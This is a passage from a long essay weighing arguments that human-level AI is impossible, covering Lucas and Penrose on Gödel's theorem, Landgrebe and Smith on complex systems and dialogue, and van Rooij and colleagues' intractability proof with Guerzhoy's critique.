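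Lucas thought the last point irrelevant because he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. A single difference would show that they are not the same, even if it concerned a question that he admitted was "niggling, even trivial". He is right about this, but he still has to show that people are free of the limit.

*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a sentence that the philosopher Whiteley used against Lucas in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so it seems to be true. The rest of us can assert it consistently, but nobody would conclude that we have a power of reasoning that Lucas lacks.

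Turing's remark about mistakes can be extended to a program that initially answers "runs forever" for every computation, and changes its answer to "stops" if the computation stops. The program eventually settles on the right answer for each computation, but it cannot determine which of its current answers are final. No formal system that proves only truths can prove all the answers the program settles on. These answers include the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, because each of these sentences amounts to the claim that a search for a certain proof will never end.

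Lucas considered a machine of roughly this sort, which the logician Hartley Rogers had suggested. It would adopt unproved statements as axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that Gödel's method works on any such machine that follows definite rules. But Gödel's theorem covers statements that a machine can list without retracting any, not the statements that a machine will keep in the end if it can retract some, as mathematicians do.

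### Seeing that the sentence is true

The weakest step in Lucas's argument is the third. Gödel showed only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert the sentence outright, we have to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia.

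We don't always know whether a system is consistent. In 1961, nobody knew whether ordinary arithmetic would stay consistent with Fermat's last theorem added as an axiom. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If it were false, the system could prove a counterexample by calculation and would contradict itself. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. So although Lucas could have written down this system's Gödel sentence in 1961, he couldn't have seen that it was true without settling Fermat's last theorem, which Wiles proved only in the 1990s.

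A machine with all of our mathematical ability would be much harder to judge. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a neat list of axioms and rules. We could translate it into a formal system, but the rules might be about as complicated as the simulation itself, and we could not tell by studying them that they never lead to a falsehood.

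Lucas replied that we can at least know that *we* are consistent. He granted that people contradict themselves, but called these contradictions mistakes that we correct when we notice them. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people are not willing to say just anything. He also argued that we must assume our own consistency to think at all.

But an assumption can be indispensable and still false. As Lucas admitted, a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. The common-sense theory of sets seemed obviously right until mathematicians found it was inconsistent. Even if Lucas does know that he is consistent, he can't infer from this that a particular machine is consistent unless he also knows that the machine proves only what he can prove.

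### A machine that can't know its own program

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an essay that first appeared in 1967, turned that last point into a proof. Suppose I can prove only truths, and somebody gives me the program of a machine M. Benacerraf showed that these three claims can't all be true:

- I can prove that M is able to do ordinary arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything M proves is something I could prove.
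- M can prove everything that I can.

If the second claim is true, I can prove that M is consistent, since I prove only truths. If the third is also true, M can prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent machine. Lucas concludes that the third claim is false. But the second could be false instead, in which case I may be a machine whose program I can't recognise as my own, a possibility Benacerraf discussed.

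Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, notes that although a person can't prove that they are a particular machine, they might have very good inductive evidence for it. Gödel held much the same view. Krajewski quotes a 1972 remark in which Gödel said that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by observation, but that nobody could prove it was equivalent.

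Emil Post, another pioneer of mathematical logic, rejected the conclusion that man is not a machine, but thought that man can't construct a machine "which can do all the thinking he can". That would be a serious obstacle to AGI if it were true. But Gödel's theorem only stops us from both building such a machine and proving that it is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Engineers train neural networks without such a proof and don't need one.

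### Penrose's replies

Penrose (1996), answering nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, maintained that human mathematical understanding goes beyond computation. He noted that none of the nine had disputed a weaker conclusion, that mathematicians don't find truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepts it. Even if this conclusion is true, mathematicians could be using an algorithm too complicated for them to check. Penrose grants that this is logically possible but finds it very hard to believe.

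Penrose doubts that natural selection could have produced such an algorithm. Mathematicians can see the truth of statements that lie beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and this ability was no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks that selection favoured a general power of understanding, which can't be computational. But chess was no use to our ancestors either, and computers play it very well. Selection could equally have favoured a general computational ability to learn and reason, which people later applied to mathematics.

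Penrose also argues that the builders of a mathematical robot would know the methods that produced it, even if they couldn't follow its finished program. He says they could use those methods to construct a formal system that captures what the robot can prove. But knowing how engineers trained a network doesn't tell us that it will never assert a falsehood, and unless we know that, we can't assert its Gödel sentence.

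The robot might escape Penrose's argument by making mistakes, as people do. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they could see in principle. The argument is therefore about an ideal mathematician, and a machine could fall short of that ideal and still be better than every mathematician who has ever lived.

Penrose's second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the machine:

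1. Suppose a formal system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians. Penrose shortens this to "I am F".
2. These methods are sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
3. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from "I am F" by human methods of proof, so F′ should be able to derive it too.
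5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers considers this much better than Lucas's argument, but rejects the assumption in the second step that we can be certain of our own soundness. He shows that such certainty can lead to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer. Gödel's method lets us construct a sentence K that amounts to "I do not believe K". If I believed K, I would believe something false, and I am certain that I never do that. So I conclude that I don't believe K. But that is what K states, so I also believe K, which is a contradiction.

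Penrose replied that the trouble comes from letting a reasoner hold beliefs on any subject. His argument needs only statements that a particular computation will never stop. He imagines an oracle that always knows whether such a statement is true and asserts only statements of this kind. The oracle can trust itself without contradiction because it is not a computer, so a sentence about what it believes is not one of the statements it is allowed to assert.

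This shows that certainty about one's own soundness is not always contradictory. A reasoner that no computer could imitate might have it, while Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent computer from proving its own soundness. But Penrose hasn't shown that people are like the oracle. We may have good reason to be very confident in our methods without being certain of them. Then we have good grounds to believe the Gödel sentence in step 3 but no proof of it, and the contradiction disappears. A machine could have the same confidence in its own methods.

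### If the argument were sound

Even if Lucas is right, his conclusion doesn't rule out a superintelligence. He accepts that machines may do better than people "in nearly all respects", and claims only that each machine has one weakness. A superintelligence needs to far exceed the best humans only at *nearly* all intellectual tasks. Lucas even allows that a sufficiently complicated device might answer the Gödel question correctly, but he would then say that its builders had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in his sense.

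Penrose's conclusion is more of a threat, because he thinks that careful questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked real understanding. He infers that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate and that is governed by laws physicists have yet to discover. But if physicists discovered those laws, engineers might be able to build a device that used the same process, and it would still be an AI in Chalmers's broad sense.

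Even an ordinary computer could surpass us by a wide margin. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, consider the standard axioms of set theory more than sufficient to formalise the core of present-day mathematics. A machine limited to those axioms could prove more theorems than anyone could read in a lifetime. We believe the Gödel sentence of set theory because we believe set theory is consistent, and we could give the machine that assumption as another axiom.

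The AI systems that settled long-open conjectures in 2026 show this practical ability, but they don't refute Lucas or Penrose, because a computer-checked proof is a proof inside a formal system and neither man denied that machines could find those. Dean and Naibo point out that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has such a proof, and they expect open questions to stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people.

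An intelligence explosion would not obviously require any machine to prove its own Gödel sentence. A machine can test a new learning algorithm by running it, although a machine that first had to prove its successor trustworthy could run into Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

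## Whether a brain is too complex to be modelled

Lucas and Penrose tried to find truths that no computer could establish. Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that a computer can only run models that someone has obtained, and that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a human mind. Their critics mostly dispute whether building an AGI requires such a model, and don't claim to have one.

### The argument in six steps

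Rapaport reconstructs the argument of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in eight steps. A shorter version, with the third step added from the authors' foreword, goes like this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, software needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
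4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can build an AGI.
6. So there will be no machine that exceeds human intelligence, and no singularity.

This is close to Landgrebe and Smith's own wording. They write that "the only way to engineer" such a machine is to emulate "the human neurocognitive system". Rapaport also reads them as demanding a perfect model, but they deny this. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) explains in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* that they count a model as adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand.

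In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, because even a partial disturbance such as intoxication impairs it. The effect of intoxication shows that human intelligence depends on a working brain, but not that all intelligence does. Similarly, a steam engine stops when its boiler cracks, but an electric motor can do the same work without a boiler.

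### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a logic system if explicit equations can capture its behaviour. A pendulum clock comes close. Its parts keep the same roles, little outside the case affects them, and an engineer can calculate where the hands will be tomorrow. Complex systems include the weather, economies and all living things. Simon lists seven properties that the book attributes to them:

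- Their parts, and even the kinds of part, change over time.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways and can change their function.
- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- They are non-ergodic, so averages are a poor guide to the path they will take.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between system and surroundings keeps shifting.
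- They are chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

Rapaport notes that the book also comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions. On that definition the fourth premise is trivially true, but the authors would have to prove that the brain is complex. If "complex" just means having the seven properties, the brain probably qualifies, although Simon doubts that a healthy brain is very chaotic. The authors would then have to prove that nobody can model such a system adequately.

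The seven properties make modelling harder but do not rule it out. The motion of even three bodies under gravity has no general exact solution and can be chaotic, but Simon points out that NASA has found approximations good enough for its recent missions to asteroids.

Brains are much harder to model. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on the book, gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all the connections between them but still couldn't model the worm's behaviour. This is a problem for arguments that AGI will come from copying a brain, such as Chalmers's argument from emulation, but it matters less for machine learning.

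Landgrebe and Smith hold that whatever a computer runs is a logic system, however complicated. But explicit rules don't make a system predictable, as the halting problem shows. Simon adds that neural networks have some of the seven properties during training. For example, training can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, which makes it non-ergodic.

### The average player and the typical player

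A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over many parallel cases. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an undisturbed bottle of water. Over a long enough period, the share of time one molecule spends in any part of the bottle equals the share of all the molecules found in that part at any one moment.

For a non-ergodic process they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Across many players, average wealth is multiplied each round by

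½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so it grows by 5 per cent. But a single player who keeps going wins about half the rounds and loses about half. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which for each round comes to

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

The typical player therefore loses about 5 per cent a round. After two rounds, four players, one for each possible run of luck, hold 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times their original stake. The average is up by about 10 per cent, although three of the four have lost money.

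If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven is ahead. The average is high because a few players have become extremely rich, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

### From the gamble to machine learning

The argument now moves from averages to learning. Training lowers a model's average loss on a set of examples, but what developers want is a low expected loss on the cases it will meet in use:

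R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with x and y drawn from the distribution D

The average over the examples is a good estimate of R if the examples also come from D. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, so nobody can sample them adequately. They conclude that the inputs a model receives in use will always come from a different distribution than its training examples, so a low training loss gives "no guarantee as to future performance".

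Distribution shift is a weakness of machine learning, but it doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. The rules of Peters's gamble never change, so a model trained on a few thousand rounds could learn the two multipliers and their odds, and would be just as accurate about the millionth round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is simple and that real complex systems lack its regularity. If so, the gamble illustrates what "non-ergodic" means but doesn't support the claim that such processes can't be learned.

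Non-ergodic processes can be easy to learn. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another that does so 10 per cent of the time, and somebody draws one at random and tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic because any single history averages 90 or 10 per cent heads, while the average over many histories is 50 per cent. But a model trained on many such histories would learn to infer the coin from the first few tosses. After three heads in a row, the odds that it is the first coin are 729 to 1. Language models do something similar when they adapt to the text they are given.

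Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic system, as when a model trained on summer data forecasts winter weather.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will fail. Someone who learned addition on two-digit numbers has no statistical guarantee of adding ten-digit numbers correctly, but will do well if they have learned the rule. Experiments are needed to find out how often today's models learn such rules, because this can't be deduced from a definition of ergodicity.

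Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where a token is a word or a piece of one. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost every long answer a language model gives is a new sequence, as were models' proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades.

Landgrebe and Smith might reply that mathematics is a closed world. In 2022 Smith accepted that machine learning can outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", according to the University at Buffalo, but denied that it could discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment. Software work falls between the two, because agents have to deal with unfamiliar code and vague requests. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith call language models "very effective and efficient" at it if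 people review the output carefully. Their prediction is more plausible for jobs that last for months and involve people whose aims keep changing, but their argument requires it to hold for every future machine.

### What a neural network can approximate

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical arguments for the possibility of AGI. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. In its usual form it concerns a network with a single hidden layer:

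g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b)

The network takes weighted sums of its inputs (using A and b), applies a fixed function σ to each, and adds up the results with further weights (C). If σ is not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f over a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small, some network of this form stays within ε of f over the whole range.

Suppose that f(x) = x² and that σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each hidden unit can then start a new straight segment in the network's graph. Between 0 and 1, a network with ten units can match the curve to within 0.0025, and one with a hundred units can match it to within 0.000025. This accuracy is not guaranteed outside that range. At x = 10, the ten-unit network gives 18.1 instead of 100.

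If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, the universal approximation theorem implies that some neural network could approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and that training might never find it. They add that the theorem covers a fixed range of inputs, whereas the situations a person can meet in life have no fixed range. The theorem also assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that a complex system has one.

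The first two answers are correct, and the failure at x = 10 shows why the second matters. The third is less convincing. People react differently to the same greeting on different days, so their reply isn't a function of the greeting alone, but it may be a function of the greeting and everything that has happened to them. A network can take some of that history as input. Nobody could record all of it, so the difficulty is again finding a good enough function from limited data. Neither the theorem nor Landgrebe and Smith's argument settles whether that is possible.

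### Whether physics is computable

The other argument starts from physics. The original Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that a person could carry out by following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger claim, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

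On this view, AGI is possible in principle because the brain is a finite physical system. If we treat it as isolated from its surroundings, its state changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and forces in the system, and ħ is a constant of nature. A universal quantum computer could calculate this change to any desired accuracy, and so could simulate the brain.

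Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is entirely physical. They first reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about physics, which is true. They also point out that simulating a brain would require the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody could measure all that, so the principle gives no practical way to build an AGI.

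But they are asking for more than an AGI requires. Simon distinguishes between modelling a particular hurricane well enough to predict where it will come ashore and producing a realistic hurricane. Copying a particular person's mind would require the first kind of accuracy. An AGI needs only human-level intelligence, and it might differ from every person who has ever lived. Simon grants that someone still has to show that we could build one.

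Landgrebe and Smith's last answer is that even an exact simulation of a brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. This seems to miss the point, because the person whose brain was simulated couldn't predict an open environment either. If the simulation coped with new situations as well as that person did, it would be an AGI by their own definition.

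### Ladders, rockets and partial models

Besides objecting that Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out new ways to model a complex system, Rapaport argues that AGI might not need one.

Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system from emulating it. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any means. It emulates the other if it also works the same way internally. Two programs that sort a list of names by different methods simulate but do not emulate each other. He thinks simulation is enough for AGI, and that it only has to come within the range of human ability. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder could be long enough.

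This is a strong objection to the second premise. Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes to AGI, partly because any machine, however it works, would have to act in a world full of complex systems. They think "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that takes over complex tasks from people. They want self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Rapaport answers that human drivers don't offer that either, and that a car with fewer serious accidents than people have would be good enough.

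In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that machines can partly emulate a complex system, as a forecast does the weather. Rapaport says that humans also have only partial models and could not act without them, because taking in every detail of our surroundings would overwhelm us. In his view, an AGI would also need to leave most details of the world out of its model.

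The book's best answer to this is that the results of an approximate model "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a claim about intractability, but it fits chaos better. Suppose a machine's estimate of an object's position is initially off by a millimetre, and the error doubles every second. After 20 seconds the error is more than a kilometre. But if the machine takes a new measurement every second, accurate to a millimetre, the error never exceeds two millimetres. Drivers do roughly this when they keep looking at the road instead of planning the whole journey in advance. Chaos limits long-range forecasting, for any machine and for us, but it is much less of a barrier to acting well from moment to moment.

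### How people cope

If nothing that learns from a limited past can cope with a complex world, humans shouldn't be able to either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a computer can only run mathematical models, but the brain doesn't work that way. They argue that it is itself a complex system and can respond adequately to a situation without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence.

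This answer is consistent and doesn't appeal to anything supernatural, but it weakens the case against machines. If people manage without an adequate model of the world, the world's complexity can't be enough to make general intelligence impossible. Landgrebe and Smith need a separate reason why no program could acquire the ability that brains have. It isn't enough that nobody knows how to write that ability down, because training doesn't require anyone to, as with Denning's tacit knowledge.

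In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith put more weight on practical intelligence, which operates below the level of consciousness. They say that no relevant training data could ever be available for it. Much of it does go unrecorded, but a robot can generate its own data by trying things out.

Simon doubts that we cope with complex systems as well as the argument suggests. Few people could be said to cope with a hurricane or a stock-market crash, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. So either we don't really cope with complex systems, and an AGI needn't either, or we cope with the help of imperfect models, and such models can be enough.

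Astral Codex Ten instead concludes from the same material that complexity may not stop anyone from building an intelligent machine, since engineers often build things they don't fully understand. But complexity may prevent them from ever proving that the machine is safe.

### Whether machines can master conversation

Landgrebe and Smith's claims about conversation are easier to check. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that an AGI would have to master human dialogue and that no computer could, for mathematical reasons. The paper also appeared as *There is no general AI: Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test* (Landgrebe, 2019).

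Their main example is a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary makes a remark that takes Jack back to something from the third, which reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. He replies with that experience in mind, so his reply makes sense to him but completely surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith call such replies erratic. Many standard models of a process over time assume that the next step depends only on the present state (the Markov assumption), and dialogue violates this. They argue that machine learning doesn't help, because conversations vary almost without limit and no collection of examples could cover them. They also argue that a machine can't learn by trial and error, as game-playing programs do, because a conversation has no winner and so no automatic score.

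They found support in the systems of the time. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce gave bland replies and became less coherent as a conversation went on, which they thought would show anyone immediately that it was a machine. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, answered only 4.1 per cent of questions correctly in one test.

Progress in language models has weakened these arguments. GPT-2 worked by predicting each word from the words before it, and its far more capable successors are still built on this method. They take the earlier conversation as input, so a remark from the third round is still available in the seventh. They haven't been trained on every possible conversation, and evidently don't need to be. Lacking an automatic score, developers trained models on people's judgements of which answers are better. A machine in Jack's place only has to say something sensible of its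 own, without predicting what Jack would have said.

The full claim is harder to refute. Landgrebe and Smith set four conditions for a machine that has mastered dialogue. It must talk for any length of time without the other person making special allowances, and it must do more than react to prompts. It must also speak aloud and see the person it is talking to, so that it can respond to gestures and expressions. The San Diego games in which GPT-5 usually passed for the human were short and typed, and the players couldn't see each other. The results contradict the paper's expectation that most people would quickly notice they were talking to a machine, but the games don't meet its conditions.

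A machine might fail to meet those conditions for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith want it to show the whole range of human reactions, including misunderstandings and drunken slurring. They also think a machine can't sustain a lively conversation without a personality and a life story, but an engineer or a mathematician could work without either. At the end of the paper, they allow that even something without our biology could evolve to hold convincing conversations, given enough time and environmental pressure, if it had real intentions and could modify itself, as our ancestors did through inherited changes.

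## Whether learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could gather the data needed to model human behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning such behaviour would be intractable even for an imaginary engineer with perfect data. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so allow that some program could behave as a person does, but they deny that anyone could find such a program by machine learning, which is how the leading AI companies are trying to reach AGI.

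### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and come from the same distribution as the situations the machine will face. She can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so the authors reason that if her problem is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

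They call the problem AI-by-Learning. In words, it is to find a program that behaves approximately as people do, given a way of drawing examples of human behaviour. The precise version uses these symbols:

- s is a situation, described by a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complicated situations can be.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s.
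- D is the distribution from which the examples come.
- K is the greatest length the program may have.

Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), with s drawn from D

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random guess is humanlike. If a person might give any of ten replies to a remark, out of a thousand possible ones, that probability is 1 per cent. The machine has to beat this by a non-negligible margin ε(n), meaning one that stays above 1/nᵈ for large n, for some fixed d.

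A margin of 1/n² counts as non-negligible. When n is 100, it is one in ten thousand, so a machine that gave a humanlike reply 1.01 per cent of the time would pass. A margin of 1/2ⁿ is too small to count, because at the same n it is about one in 10³⁰, which no feasible number of trials could detect. The learning method itself also needs only a non-negligible chance of success. The authors set this very low standard deliberately so that their result would cover anything more ambitious.

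### The proof

Nobody can inspect methods that don't exist yet, so the authors use a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. For example, anyone with a machine that squares numbers quickly can also multiply quickly, because

a × b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

To multiply 7 by 5, we can square their sum, 12, and then each number, which gives 144, 49 and 25. Half of 144 − 49 − 25 is 35. So if multiplication had to be slow, squaring would have to be slow too, though in fact both are fast. But this argument requires a machine that can square whatever numbers come up. A machine that could square only powers of ten would not help us multiply 7 by 5.

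In place of multiplication, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. Each example consists of a string x of n zeros and ones, followed by a single digit y that is also 0 or 1. One of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program, no longer than k, predicts y from x every time.
2. No program that short predicts y with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n, this is practically the same as tossing a coin.

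The problem is to tell which. This is hard because a short program can scramble x so thoroughly that its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly. We could treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, let M learn from the examples, and test the program it produces on fresh examples. We would repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program did clearly better than chance, we would answer that the first case holds, and otherwise the second. In the first case a good program exists, so M will almost certainly produce one that beats chance if we run it often enough. No such program exists in the second case.

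So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give us a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and in turn for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think this is impossible because they believe that NP is larger than P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, though nobody has proved that NP is larger. On that assumption, the authors conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist, and they call this result the Ingenia theorem.

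### Decoys and autocorrect

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys", which seem human only until somebody tests them rigorously. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could quickly make the pieces and put them together, they would have a fast method for building the whole.

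They also write that, however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This is less damaging than it sounds. If n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so a machine that was right in 99 per cent of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

The authors need, and make, the much stronger claim that AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard. That claim is hard to believe of language models, which choose a plausible next word far more often than someone picking words at random from a dictionary. Gyges objects in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the argument would also rule out phone autocorrect.

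Gyges compares the proof to creationist arguments that a working protein could never arise because almost all possible proteins are useless. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the proof relies on the reduction. The authors count some 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation only to illustrate the difficulty. Still, autocorrect works, so either the proof contains a mistake or it is about something other than human behaviour.

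### Whose data?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the flaw in the proof to a change in the meaning of the symbol D. In the statement of Dr. Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

The reduction works only with the second meaning, because it gives M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. The authors say that this problem has no special connection to human cognition. A method that learned well from human behaviour might fail on those examples, just as a machine that squares only powers of ten is no help with 7 × 5. In their appendix, they require M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". They prove that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists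 have broadly accepted since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned from examples. The proof doesn't establish whether human behaviour is among them.

Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace human behaviour with the photographs' labels, every step of the proof still holds. We would then conclude that learning to recognise the images is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

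Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size, whereas their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with n. That answer would not work against Guerzhoy's simpler example. The same substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones, a task that is easy for images of any size.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy reads both the paper and a social-media post by van Rooij as suggesting that the proof is safer because D must at least be efficient to sample. But this requirement hardly restricts D, since a computer can also efficiently produce gibberish that no person would utter.

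The objection also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Her perfect data and low standard make it easier, but her method must cope with every possible source of data, which makes it harder. So the theorem doesn't set a minimum difficulty for the real task.

### Hard problems with easy cases

A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case shows that no fast method solves every instance, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together.

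Suppose the conditions concern who comes to a party, and each mentions three guests, such as "Ann or Bob or Carol comes". No known method is fast for every list of such conditions. The problem is easy if each condition mentions only two guests. "Ann or Bob comes" means that if Ann stays away, Bob has to come. That may force somebody else to stay away, and so on. If these forced decisions never conflict, we can keep them and move on to the remaining guests. If they do conflict, we try again with Ann present, and if that fails too, the conditions can't all be met. With three guests to a condition, Ann's absence still leaves a choice between Bob and Carol, and other conditions can add more choices, so the number of combinations to check can multiply.

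Some SAT instances are easy, so anyone who calls a particular instance intractable because SAT is hard must show that it isn't one of the easy ones. Van Rooij and colleagues need a similar argument about human behaviour. They use a result by Hirahara, who is explicit that the standard mathematical model of learning is about worst cases. Hirahara and Nanashima write in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that a learner in this model must learn all the functions in a class, on all distributions of examples.

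Dean and Naibo describe the general problem of finding proofs, which has infinitely many instances, as provably hard. AI systems have nevertheless proved many of the particular conjectures that mathematicians cared about. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI is already bringing most of the benefits we would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. Codes are an exception because their designers try to remove any pattern that a learner could use.

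A learner needs suitable built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, to use a pattern. The network that mastered ImageNet checked every part of an image for the same small features, so whatever it learned about an edge or an eye in one corner also applied in the others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no bias helps with every conceivable problem, but a good one can make a particular kind of data much easier to learn. Nobody has shown that a suitable bias for human behaviour can't exist.

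### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof. In a 2026 paper, van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against letting AI replace human thinking in research, as Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reports. They rely on the theorem in making their case but don't answer Guerzhoy's objection.

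To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn despite its structure, even for a learner whose inductive bias suits it.

A proof that no fast method exists would need a definition that covers a whole family of distributions, perhaps one for every culture that people might have developed. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one that ignores the examples and prints a program that behaves like a person. Nobody knows how to write that program, but the method would be fast, and it would always succeed if the data always came from the same distribution.

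Another possible repair starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms. A person could encrypt messages by hand, and no learner could work out the secret key from the encrypted messages. Guerzhoy replies that the task might become easy if the data included the person's working, and would be unnatural if the data left out both the working and the key. He also doubts that people carry out many algorithms that nobody has already written as code, and a model could learn directly from that code.

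This repair has two further problems. Other people couldn't learn the secret key from the encrypted messages either, so a machine's failure to do so would not make it less intelligent than we are. In AI-by-Learning, a program's score is its average over all situations, so a machine that was hopeless at predicting encrypted messages could still pass easily by doing well on everything else.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that machine learning will produce it.

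### Evolution and children

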